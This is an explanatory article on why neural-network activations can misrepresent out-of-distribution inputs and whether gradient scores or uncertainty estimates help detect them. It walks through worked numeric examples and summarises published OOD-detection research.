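# Why neural-network activations can misrepresent unfamiliar inputs, and whether gradients or uncertainty estimates can help

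## What are activations, gradients and uncertainty estimates, and what is an unfamiliar input?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the network on many examples, compares each output with the desired one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. The trained network usually does well on new examples from the same source but is less reliable on other material. For example, a classifier with ten possible answers will give one of those ten for a photograph of an eleventh kind of object, often with high confidence.

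Researchers have therefore looked for warning signs in numbers computed from the network itself, mainly its activations, its gradients and estimates of its uncertainty.

### One input through a small classifier

This example uses a network that sorts animals into cats and dogs from two measurements. It is too small to be useful, but large classifiers use the same steps. The input and first-layer weights below come from the worked example in *Backpropagation*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning. The network here has two outputs instead of the original's one.

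The input is the pair (1, 2). The first layer has two units, A and B. Each unit multiplies the input numbers by its own weights, which are parameters, and adds the products. Unit A has weights 1 and −1, so it gets 1 − 2 = −1. Unit B has weights 0 and 1, so it gets 2. Both then apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The units output 0 and 2, and these outputs are the activations. In a trained network, some activations, or some directions (weighted combinations of many activations), respond to features, which are properties of the input such as fur or a curved edge.

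The second layer turns the activations into one score per class, called a logit. Let the cat logit be B minus A, which is 2, and the dog logit be A, which is 0. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Here e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, so the forward pass ends with an output of 0.88 for cat and 0.12 for dog.

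Computing a gradient also requires a target to compare the output with. The usual measure of error, or loss, is the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability on the target class. The loss is about 0.13 if the target is "cat" and 2.13 if it is "dog". The backward pass works from the loss towards the input and computes, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone moved slightly. With the target "cat", the rate for the weight from unit B to the cat logit is −0.24, so raising that weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by about 0.0024. The rate is zero for all four weights into and out of unit A, because A was switched off. Together, the eight rates are the gradient with respect to the parameters.

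If the target changes to "dog", the rate for that same B-to-cat weight becomes +1.76, although the input and the activations stay the same. Nobody knows the right answer when the network is in use, so researchers use an artificial target. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (Lee, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) uses a "confounding label", which combines several classes, for instance all of them at once. For language models, *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) computes the gradient for fixed replies such as "Sure" and "Unfortunately", whatever the model would have answered. A gradient score is a number computed from one input's gradient, such as the gradient's overall size, and used to judge how familiar the input is.

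Gradients are also much longer lists than activations. For a single picture, the textbook's larger example, a classifier for small pictures of clothing, produces 256 hidden activations and 203,530 gradient entries, one for each parameter. The backward pass that computes the gradient takes at most about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. The longer list doesn't necessarily contain more information, because a few numbers can determine all of its entries.

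The simplest uncertainty estimate is the softmax probability itself. A probability of 0.88 for cat leaves 0.12 of label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the known answers is right. Other methods train several networks on the same data and measure how much their answers disagree. This disagreement is meant to capture epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt that comes from limited data. Nemani, Biggio and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics*, contrast epistemic uncertainty with noise, such as sensor error, which would persist however much data an engineer collected.

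An activation measures how strongly the network responds to an input in terms of what it learned, a gradient measures how the loss would change if the network changed slightly, and an uncertainty estimate measures doubt about the answer. None of them measures unfamiliarity by definition, so anyone who uses one that way is assuming that it is correlated with unfamiliarity.

### What counts as unfamiliar

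An unfamiliar input is a kind of input that the relevant training data did not cover. Researchers call an input in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no definition of "different" even in the founding papers, and supplied their own in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a widely used benchmark. One source is OOD relative to another if, for any share below 100%, some region contains more than that share of the first source's data and practically none of the second's. Each region is a set of inputs paired with labels, so a photograph of a car labelled "car" is OOD for a dataset of animals, which has no such label.

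Data can move away from the training set through semantic shift, where the classes are new, or covariate shift, where the classes stay the same but look different. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) formally defines semantic shift as having no overlap between the training and test labels, and covariate shift as a change in the distribution of images, P(x), that leaves the relationship between image and label, P(y|x), unchanged. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes. Its example of semantic shift is a bicycle shown to a system with no such category, and its example of covariate shift is night-time, when the system's categories are still present but harder to make out.

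Researchers disagree about whether an altered photograph of a familiar object is OOD. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution because they think a dog classifier should still recognise it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, by Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), includes blurred and brightened photographs in its OOD sets. It also shows that someone has to choose where OOD begins, because accuracy can fall gradually as the images change. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues tested a classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it was right on 93.7% of the original test images. When they increased the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%.

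Researchers also grade new classes by difficulty. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near-OOD sets in OpenOOD contain photographs of other single objects, such as bottles and apples. The far-OOD sets contain handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. According to *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD data differ from the training data only in class, while far-OOD data also differ in appearance. A detector can therefore do well on far-OOD data by picking up crude differences in appearance, without capturing what the new object is. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, Zhang and colleagues could not sort the sets by meaning, so they sorted them by how well existing detectors scored.

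### Three tasks that are easy to confuse

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means identifying unfamiliar inputs. Failure prediction means estimating whether the network's answer is wrong. Probing means testing whether a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is true, can be determined from the activations.

Guérin and colleagues use example images to show that OOD detection differs from failure prediction. The classifier fails on most images under the strongest brightening, but it correctly labels one of a cat, which an ideal OOD detector would reject. It mislabels an unaltered frog from the ordinary test set, and an ideal OOD detector would accept that image despite the error. A classifier can be right about an OOD input only under covariate shift, because a classifier with no category for bicycles cannot label a bicycle correctly.

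One network can also be better than another at detecting unfamiliar inputs but worse at detecting its own mistakes. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained the same architecture twice on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with a hundred classes. They trained it once in the standard way and once with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at separating CIFAR-100 photographs from handwritten digits, but its confidence was a worse guide to its own mistakes on CIFAR-100. They propose giving each input two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input belongs to the familiar data and one for whether to trust the label.

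A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen property from a network's activations. Belinkov (2021) warns in *Probing Classifiers* that a successful probe shows that the property can be recovered from the activations, but not that the network uses it to reach its answers.

### Whose training data?

Using a probe adds a second training dataset. Belinkov distinguishes the original dataset, used to train the network, from the probing dataset, used to train the probe on top of it. An input can be unfamiliar relative to one dataset but not the other.

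In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) gave four open language models medical exam questions, each with a proposed answer. They recorded the activations at the end of the prompt and fitted a linear probe to separate right answers from wrong ones. When they tested the probe on questions from other medical exam collections, it did clearly worse, although the language models had not changed. The new questions were outside the probe's training data, but that alone does not make them unfamiliar to the language models, which were trained on enormous quantities of text.

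Some OOD detectors, including those that Guérin and colleagues tested, use only the classifier's own training set. Others need examples of OOD inputs, either to train on or to tune their settings. These examples must not resemble the OOD inputs in the test too closely. Zhang and colleagues keep the categories in these examples separate from those in the test. In the first version of their benchmark, some categories overlapped, which turned the detection of unknown classes into ordinary classification of known ones.

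### How researchers score a detector

Suppose a detector gives ten inputs a score for unfamiliarity, where higher means more unfamiliar.

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| In-distribution | 10, 20, 30, 40, 70 |
| OOD | 25, 60, 80, 90, 95 |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case (here an OOD input) scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Five inputs of each kind make 25 pairs. The OOD input scoring 25 outranks two in-distribution inputs, the one scoring 60 outranks four, and the other three outrank all five. The OOD input therefore ranks higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC can measure any detector that separates two kinds of case, including probes. The AUROC of the medical probe of Mishra and colleagues fell by 0.12 on one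 of the other exam collections and by 0.21 on another.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. With only five in-distribution inputs, the detector must accept all of them to reach 95%, so the threshold has to be 70. The OOD inputs at 25 and 60 fall below it, so FPR95 is 40%. Lower values are better. A detector with a fairly good AUROC can still accept a large share of OOD inputs at this threshold.

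Some papers reverse this measure. Zhang and colleagues, for example, define it with OOD inputs as the positive cases. Read literally, their definition means catching 95% of the OOD inputs and measuring the share of familiar inputs flagged by mistake. For the same ten scores in the example, that share is 60%.

Both measures depend on which inputs count as in-distribution. Suppose the one at 70 is a familiar photograph that the classifier gets wrong. Excluding it raises AUROC to 0.90 and halves FPR95 to 20%, with no change to the detector. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) shows this effect on real benchmarks. It compares the highest softmax probability, the simplest uncertainty estimate, with GradNorm, a gradient score from *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021). With all ImageNet validation images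 as the in-distribution set, the softmax score's FPR95 was 27.54% worse than GradNorm's. With only the correctly classified images, it was 16.55% better. The result of comparing gradients with a simpler signal can therefore depend on whether the test mixes failure prediction into OOD detection.

### The argument and two objections

The argument for looking beyond activations is that they describe an input only in terms of features the network already has. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, argue that gradients show how the network would have to change to represent the input properly, so an input that needs missing features should stand out in the gradient even if its activations look ordinary. Lee and colleagues make the same argument for image classifiers, and Kamat and colleagues extend it to language models, though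 their task is to predict wrong answers. Uncertainty estimates might help for a similar reason, since networks that agree on the training data may disagree away from it. One objection is that gradients only repackage the activations and outputs they are computed from. The GradNorm paper itself splits its score into a feature part and an output part, and *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* (2022) concludes that earlier gradient methods use only information that is easier to get by other means. The other objection is that the usual signals don't measure whether an input is unfamiliar. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that training a network only to tell cats from dogs does not require it to learn what distinguishes an airplane from both, and that uncertainty about the label, including epistemic uncertainty,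 is different from uncertainty about where the input came from.

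## Why can activations misrepresent an input unlike the training data?

Training changes a network only to lower its loss on the training examples, so it doesn't push the network to respond to properties of the input that don't affect that loss. Some of these properties vary in the training data but don't help predict the label, such as pen-stroke thickness in a collection of handwritten digits. Others never vary, such as being an X-ray in a collection of only X-rays. If an unfamiliar input differs from the training data in one of these properties, the network may have no feature that responds to the difference.

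### An input that is always zero

If a unit computes a = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and x₂ is 0 in every training example, the gradient for w₂ is always zero during training, because it equals the rate at which the loss changes with a, multiplied by x₂. These examples therefore never change w₂, and its final value depends on something other than the data.

One possibility is weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The gradient counteracts this shrinkage for useful weights, but not for w₂. If w₂ starts at 0.5 and loses 0.1% of its value at each step, it falls to about 0.18 after 1,000 steps and about 0.00002 after 10,000. If we treat w₂ as 0 and set w₁ to 1, the inputs (2, 0) and (2, 3) both give a = 2, so no calculation that uses only a can distinguish them.

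Without weight decay, w₂ keeps its random starting value. If that value is 0.5, the input (2, 3) gives 3.5. The unit now responds to x₂, but the response is arbitrary, because a starting value of −0.5 would have given 0.5 instead. The input (3.5, 0) also gives 3.5, so the activation can't distinguish the two inputs. If x₁ ranged from 0 to 4 in training, 3.5 is within the range of training activations. With x₁ = 2, the activation would exceed that range only if x₂ were larger. For example, (2, 10) gives 7.

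The same thing happens in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which many pixels near the border are black (zero) in every image. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) trained a network on these digits with a penalty on large weights, which has the same effect as weight decay here. The weights from the border pixels ended up near zero. Without the penalty, networks that started with smaller weights were more accurate on most kinds of corrupted digits. This fits the example, since a large leftover weight lets a meaningless pixel disturb the result.

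This can also happen with nonzero inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in training, the output depends only on the sum of their weights, so the data don't constrain the difference between the weights. Izmailov and colleagues prove this more generally for any fixed linear relationship among the inputs.

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove a broader result about idealised training that keeps only the information needed to predict the label. If every training image comes from one domain, such as satellite photographs, and the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class, then the activations carry no information about the domain. In their example, a network might label Barney, a purple cartoon character, as a dinosaur and ignore the purple. Real training discards less information, and Yang and colleagues say that their experiments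 do not prove a complete loss of domain information.

Training can also leave a property poorly represented in the activations, even if it predicts the label perfectly, when another property predicts the label equally well. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures in which shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly. After training, a probe could predict the colour from the activations almost perfectly. In some layers of one network, it predicted the shape less accurately than it could before training.

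### Describing a 1 without straight lines

Lee and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imagined networks that have the same architecture but different training data. One learns to tell handwritten 0s from 6s. It develops a feature for curves, which both digits contain, and one for the three-way junction where the loop of a 6 closes. It has no feature for straight lines, because they would not help it tell the two digits apart. When it receives a 1, it can only approximate the stroke with a combination of curves and junctions.

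The other network also trains on 7s, so it learns features for straight lines and corners. It can represent the 1 properly with its straight-line feature, even though it has no category for 1.

Lee and colleagues use the example to support their case for gradients, but it depends on assumptions about which features each network learns. A real network trained on 0s and 6s might respond well to a straight stroke, because a detector for gentle curves would probably respond to one too. A better description of an input also does not necessarily make it easier to detect as unfamiliar. The network trained on 7s might confidently label the 1 as a 7 because it has learned to detect straight lines.

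### Feature collapse

When w₂ is 0, the unit in the first example gives the same activation for a familiar input and an unfamiliar one. When this happens across a whole layer, so that different inputs produce nearly the same activations, researchers call it feature collapse.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, studied it in deep kernel learning, which attaches a statistical model called a Gaussian process to a neural network. The Gaussian process makes predictions and becomes less certain as an input gets further from the training examples. It measures that distance between activations, so it can only warn about an unfamiliar input if the network places that input far from the training data.

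One demonstration uses two clusters of points on a plane as the two classes, and a grid of other points as unrelated inputs. The trained network mapped the plane almost onto a single line. As a result, one grid point that was far from both clusters had nearly the same activations as the training data. A Gaussian process using those activations would be confident in its prediction for that point.

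The training objective encourages such misrepresentation. It rewards the model for fitting the data and penalises complexity. Once the model fits the data, the reward stays constant and training can only reduce the penalty, which is the logarithm of the determinant of a table of similarities between training inputs. For two inputs with similarity k, ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − k². It falls from 1 when k is 0 to 0.19 when k is 0.9 and about 0.02 when k is 0.99, so training can lower the penalty by moving the activations closer together. The penalty covers only the training inputs, but unfamiliar inputs pass through the same network, which moves their activations closer together too.

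van Amersfoort and colleagues then trained two deep kernel methods on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they could separate its photographs from photographs of house numbers. One method had an AUROC of 0.498, which is no better than guessing, although it labelled 93.6% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Its accuracy on familiar images gave no hint of the problem. The other method reached 0.876, so the collapse is not always complete. With a constraint on the network that discourages collapse, both reached about 0.96. The unconstrained versions also used a different architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement.

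Training also compresses activations in ordinary classifiers, which have no determinant penalty. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes neural collapse, in which the last-layer activations for each class converge on a single point. The points for C classes span only C − 1 dimensions, so those for a cat-and-dog classifier span just one. According to the paper, training on a single domain causes a particularly severe loss of dimensions. However, neural collapse describes activations for the training images, and an unfamiliar image's activations can still fall away from the class points.

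### The familiarity hypothesis

Detectors that use only activations and outputs still work fairly well on many benchmarks. Dietterich and Guyer (2022) propose in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that these detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones.

The detector they study uses the largest logit as its score and treats a low value as a sign of an unfamiliar input. An object from a new class usually activates fewer of the features that raise any logit, so the largest logit is lower. In the two-input unit with w₂ = 0, the input (0, 3) gives a = 0, and a detector could flag it because the usual x₁ is missing. The input (2, 3) gives a = 2 and passes. The new property, x₂, doesn't affect the score in either case.

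Some of the evidence concerns the norm of the activations, which measures their overall size as the square root of the sum of their squares. Dietterich and Guyer cite an experiment in which Vaze and colleagues trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Images from the other four classes produced activations with a much smaller norm. In Dietterich and Guyer's own version, an image from a known class had about 10 activations above 1 on average, while an image from a new class had 6.

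*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) suggests that activations from inputs unlike the training data may shrink as they pass through the layers because each trained layer's weights respond strongly to only a limited set of directions. Training inputs produce activations that lie mostly along those directions, while activations from unfamiliar inputs lie partly outside them. For example, a layer with weights 1 and 0 turns the input (2, 0) into 2, but turns (1.2, 1.6), which has the same norm, into only 1.2.

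As the signal shrinks, the network's constants increasingly determine its output. The output then drifts towards the best prediction possible without using the input. Kang and colleagues found this drift across eight datasets of images and text, but not for adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to mislead the network.

Dietterich and Guyer also tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background. They used PASCAL, a collection of photographs with the outline of each object marked. They trained a classifier on eight classes, including dogs and trains, and held out seven others, including cats and buses. They then blurred the object in each familiar photograph but not the background. If blurring changed a feature's activation, that feature depended at least partly on the object.

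For 857 photographs of new classes, researchers compared each feature's contribution to the largest logit with its average contribution for known classes. Almost all the variation in the novelty score came from features that raise the logit and that blurring had weakened. In the photograph with the highest novelty score, these features contributed 6.2 less to the logit than their average for known classes, and all the others together contributed about 1.3 less.

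This is good evidence about how the largest logit works as a detector, but weaker evidence about the activations themselves, because the largest logit does not reflect signs of novelty that leave the known classes' logits unchanged. The detector was also not very good on PASCAL, with an AUROC of 0.67.

Dietterich and Guyer compared the largest logit with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an input's activations are from the average for the nearest known class, allowing for how the activations normally vary together. In principle, this method can detect any unusual pattern, but on the CIFAR-10 classes its AUROC was only 0.597, against 0.883 for the largest logit. Yang and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis method did better on images from other domains. Averaged over ten single-domain datasets, its FPR95 on these images was 16.2%, against 38.9% for the highest softmax probability.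 For new classes from the same domain, the two were nearly equal, at 59.9% and 61.8%. Activations can therefore contain signs of novelty that the usual output scores miss, at least for images that are very different from the training data.

### Which inputs would such a detector miss?

The familiarity hypothesis predicts that a detector will miss a new object that appears next to a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the usual features and keeps the largest logit high. Dietterich and Guyer also expect the detector to miss adversarial inputs, since an attacker only has to raise one logit to hide a new object. They did not test either prediction.

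The PASCAL results do show a related kind of miss, in which the network represented new objects with features it had already learned. In the new-class photographs with the lowest novelty scores, the object-related features contributed more to the logit than in an average familiar photograph.

Hiding part of a familiar object removes familiar features, so the object can also be mistaken for a new one. When Dietterich and Guyer blurred the familiar PASCAL objects, the AUROC for separating them from new ones fell from 0.67 to 0.54.

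Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, argue that detectors based on familiarity consistently miss anomalies made of truly new features. They added a second score that measures how much of the input the network's computation doesn't account for. This reduced missed anomalies by up to 40% on difficult benchmarks. Average AUROC across eight datasets was 0.953, compared with 0.938 for the best earlier method. The added score compares the network's computation with the original image or with an earlier layer, so it can use information that the final activations lack.

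Some of these misses come from scoring the whole image at once. On MVTec AD, a set of photographs of manufactured items with small defects, the method of Sivaprasad and Fritz reached 0.893. PatchCore, an older method that detects only familiar features but compares small patches of the image, reached 0.991. A patch that is mostly defect has few familiar features to raise its score. For photographs with several objects, Dietterich and Guyer similarly suggest finding the objects first and scoring each one separately.

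### Do activations contain only what the network learned?

Activations can represent more than what training taught the network, contrary to a stronger version of the argument. For example, the unit with w₂ = 0.5 responds to x₂, which never varied in training. Its response was ambiguous, but a second unit can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the second unit computes b = x₁ − 0.3x₂, where −0.3 is another leftover random weight. On every training input, a and b are equal, but on (2, 3), a is 3.5 and b is 1.1. Each value might look ordinary alone, but a detector that has recorded how a and b vary together could flag the mismatch.

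In *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?*, Yi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried this with networks whose weights were entirely random. They passed normal images through the network, recorded the average activations and how they varied together, and used these statistics to score new images by Mahalanobis distance. They used the normal images only to fit the detector, not to train the network.

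| Method | AUROC on MVTec AD | AUROC on VisA |
|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.929 | 0.873 |
| Autoencoder trained on normal images | 0.691 | 0.780 |
| Best method with a pretrained network | 0.992 | 0.982 |

VisA is another collection of photographs for finding defects. On both collections, the random network did better than the autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce normal images, so activations can reveal something new without any learned features. Pretraining still helped considerably. The task also suits random features, since a scratch or a missing part changes the pixels in one place. These results don't show that random features could solve a different problem, such as recognising that an animal belongs to an unknown species.

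Training does not erase all of these initial responses. Hermann and Lampinen gave an untrained network images of large letters made of smaller letters. From its activations, a probe could identify either the large letter or the small one more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. After they trained networks to recognise one of the two, a probe identified the other less accurately, but still well above the rate for guessing. But both properties varied in the training data, so the experiment provides little evidence about properties that never vary.

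Broader training data also make a network less likely to lack a useful feature. Dietterich and Guyer trained one network on 10 classes from CIFAR-100 and another on the same 10 plus 80 others. They scored both using only the logits of the original 10. AUROC for detecting 10 further classes, which neither network had seen, was 0.757 for the first network and 0.886 for the second. Even in the 90-class network, images from new classes activated fewer features than images from familiar ones.

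Yang and colleagues found a larger effect with DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied, unlabeled images. They scored each image by how close its activations were to those of the training images. Fine-tuning DINOv2 on a single-domain dataset raised FPR95 on images from other domains from 0.9% to 25.4%, which suggests that narrow training had weakened features the network already had. Fine-tuning did help with new classes from the same domain, where FPR95 fell from 79.7% to 61.9%.

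Even a network trained on very broad data can fail to represent clear differences between images. CLIP learned to match an enormous number of photographs with their captions. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) describes pairs of photographs that CLIP represents almost identically (cosine similarity above 0.95) but that DINOv2, another vision network, represents quite differently (below 0.6). Many of the differences are obvious to a person, such as whether a dog faces left or right. CLIP probably misses them because captions seldom mention such details, so its training gave little reward for representing them.

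The same study sorted the differences into nine types and tested ten CLIP-style models, the largest with about five billion parameters. The best model matched both photographs to the right descriptions in only 39.3% of pairs. Larger models and more data helped with only two types: colour and appearance, and the state or condition of an object. The researchers picked pairs that CLIP handles badly, so these scores do not show how common such failures are. *un²CLIP* (2025) reports that further fine-tuning improved CLIP's results on these types of difference. Two sets of activations with a cosine similarity of 0.95 still differ slightly, and another way of reading them might be able to use those differences.

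## Is the information missing from the activations, or only misread?

If an unfamiliar input produces the same activations as a familiar one, no detector that uses only those activations can tell the two inputs apart. If the activations differ but a detector still misses the unfamiliar input, a better detector might catch it.

Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on ordinary classifiers suffer from both missing and misread information. Such a detector measures whether an input's activations are far from those of the training data. They object that this doesn't establish whether the input came from a different source, because a classifier has no reason to give distant activations to every input that did. They think the mismatch is too basic for a better scoring rule to fix, and they make a similar case against uncertainty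 estimates.

### The oracle test

To estimate how much information is missing, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from both in-distribution and OOD images, then tested it on other images from the same two sources. They call this classifier an oracle, because a real detector can't train on the OOD data it will later encounter. They reason that if even the oracle confuses the two kinds of image, the activations don't distinguish them. They define irreducible error as 1 minus the oracle's AUROC, so an AUROC of 0.93 would give an irreducible error of 7%.

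The activations came from just before the final layer of four ImageNet classifiers, two ResNets (an older design) and two vision transformers (ViTs, a newer one). The OOD images came from ImageNet-OOD, which contains objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and from collections of textures and of wildlife photographs. On the harder collections, the oracle could not cleanly separate the OOD images from the ImageNet ones.

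"Irreducible" is too strong for this error, because the oracle is linear, meaning that its score is a weighted sum of the activations. Suppose a layer has a single activation, which is always 2 for familiar inputs and is equally likely to be 1 or 3 for unfamiliar ones. Any linear score puts half of the unfamiliar inputs above the familiar ones and half below, so its AUROC is 0.5. But a nonlinear score, the distance from 2, separates the two groups perfectly.

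In theory, the best possible score is the probability of the activations among OOD inputs divided by their probability among in-distribution inputs. A linear score gives the same ranking if both groups follow bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and, in every direction, one group is as spread out as the other. That is unlikely for a classifier with 1,000 classes, which tends to form a separate cluster for each class. But real layers have hundreds of activations, which give a linear classifier many more ways to separate the groups than in the example, so the real gap between linear and nonlinear oracles is probably much smaller.

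*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) suggests that nonlinear methods can help. It starts from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the training activations vary most. The detector reconstructs an input's activations from those directions alone and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of unfamiliarity. The nonlinear version first scales each input's activations to the same norm, then transforms them according to the distances between inputs' activations. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, these steps made the errors for familiar photographs easier to distinguish from those for photographs of scenes. However, neither version trains on OOD images, so the comparison doesn't show how much a nonlinear oracle trained on them would gain over a linear one.

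*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) compares linear and nonlinear probes, although the task was to label corrupted CIFAR images, not to detect them. Probes with a 512-unit hidden layer were more accurate than linear ones, particularly on the third-to-last layer. This suggests that the irreducible error is an upper limit on how much information is missing from the layer that Li and colleagues tested. Earlier layers may contain more information.

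### Mahalanobis distance and irrelevant directions

A detector with no OOD examples needs a general rule for what counts as unusual. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance. For an input with activations z, its square is:

D²(z) = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

Here μ_c is the average of the training activations for class c. The covariance matrix Σ describes how activations vary around their class averages, and Σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula therefore measures each deviation relative to the normal variation in that direction and takes the distance to the nearest class. For example, suppose activations vary independently in two directions, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the class average has a squared distance of 2²/4 = 1 if it deviates in the first direction, but 2²/0.25 = 16 if it deviates in the second.

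The distance includes every direction, even those in which an unfamiliar input looks normal. Suppose the activations of familiar inputs follow a Gaussian distribution, and an OOD input is shifted by three standard deviations in one direction. The shift adds 9 to its squared distance on average. If the layer had only that direction, the squared distance of familiar inputs would average 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so an extra 9 would stand out. The larger of the two ViTs has 768 directions, so the squared distance of familiar inputs would average 768, with a standard deviation of about 39, and an extra 9 would be hard to notice.

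Li and colleagues measured how much these irrelevant directions matter. They applied PCA to the in-distribution and OOD activations together, tried keeping the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, and chose the number that gave the Mahalanobis detector its highest AUROC. This raised AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average.

They then divided the detector's total error into parts. Suppose, for illustration, that its AUROC is 0.75 with all directions and 0.86 with the best ones, while the oracle's is 0.90. The total error is 0.25, the detector's shortfall from a perfect AUROC of 1. Enough of this error to account for the oracle's own shortfall, 0.10, comes from what they call indistinguishable features. Another 0.11 comes from irrelevant features, since using only the best directions removes it, and the remaining 0.04 has other causes. For the two ViTs, irrelevant features accounted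 for nearly all of the measured gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle.

This gain isn't available in practice, because choosing the directions requires the OOD data. Directions chosen for one OOD collection also don't transfer to another. For the smaller ViT, the 32 directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made the detector clearly worse on textures and wildlife. Li and colleagues also tested Relative Mahalanobis, a variant meant to discount irrelevant directions using only in-distribution data. It helped with the ResNets, but with the ViTs it made little difference or made the results worse.

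Other changes to the distance do help without OOD data. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) divides each input's activations by their norm before computing the distance. Without this step, the distance depends strongly on the norm, and the detector can miss OOD inputs whose norm is small. Images from new classes often have small norms, as in the experiment by Vaze and colleagues that Dietterich and Guyer cite. Dividing by the norm improved detection across many networks and OOD datasets.

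Li and colleagues also improved detection of ImageNet-OOD with a ResNet-50 by gradually replacing Σ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions equally. Detection improved steadily even as the model of ImageNet activations became less accurate. They argue from this that modelling familiar data well is a different goal from detecting unfamiliar data. The improvement also means that some of the original detector's error came from the choice of Σ, not from the activations.

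In one example from Li and colleagues, the information does seem to be missing. They trained a network on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, and it classified 95% of test images correctly. When they used dogs as the OOD class, the Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, and a two-dimensional plot of the activations showed the dogs almost entirely on top of the cats. The network only had to distinguish cats from vehicles, and features common to cats and dogs are enough for that, so the overlap makes sense. But the plot leaves out the other dimensions, and the AUROC measures how well the Mahalanobis detector did, not how well an oracle could do, so the activations might still contain some differences between cats and dogs.

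### Information that the final layer ignores

The final layer can also lose information when it turns activations into logits. *COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) points out that many of this layer's weights are small, since an activation that helps to identify one class may be irrelevant to another. An unfamiliar input can therefore have unusual values in activations with small weights and barely change the logit. The paper calls this the attenuation hypothesis and uses it to explain the familiarity hypothesis, which is that detectors mostly respond to the absence of familiar features.

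For example, suppose a class has weights 2 and 0.01 for two activations. A typical member of the class has activations (4, 1), which give a logit of 8.01. An unfamiliar input with activations (4, 9) has a logit of 8.09. The second activation is nine times its usual value, but the logit rises by only 1%.

Their detector, COSTARR, uses both the original activations and the products that add up to the logit. It joins them into one list and compares that list with the average list for the predicted class. The score is:

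S = λ × ½ × (1 + cos(C, μ))

C is the input's list and μ is the class average. Their cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction and lower otherwise. The factor λ is the largest logit, rescaled so that the lowest and highest logits among correctly classified training images become 0 and 1. A high score means the input looks familiar.

In the example, the typical member's list is (4, 1, 8, 0.01), and the unfamiliar input's is (4, 9, 8, 0.09). If the typical member matches the class average exactly, its cosine is 1 and the unfamiliar input's is 0.78. If logits range from 0 to 10, the typical member scores 0.80 and the unfamiliar input scores 0.72, so COSTARR ranks the unfamiliar input as less familiar even though its logit is higher.

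Rabinowitz and colleagues illustrate this with one ImageNet class and the network Hiera-H. They compared 40 images of the class with unknown images that the network confidently assigned to it. The average logit was 8.959 for the known images and 8.143 for the unknown ones. The average COSTARR scores were 0.647 and 0.369, a much larger relative difference. Part of that difference may come from rescaling the logit, and averages don't show how much the two groups overlap.

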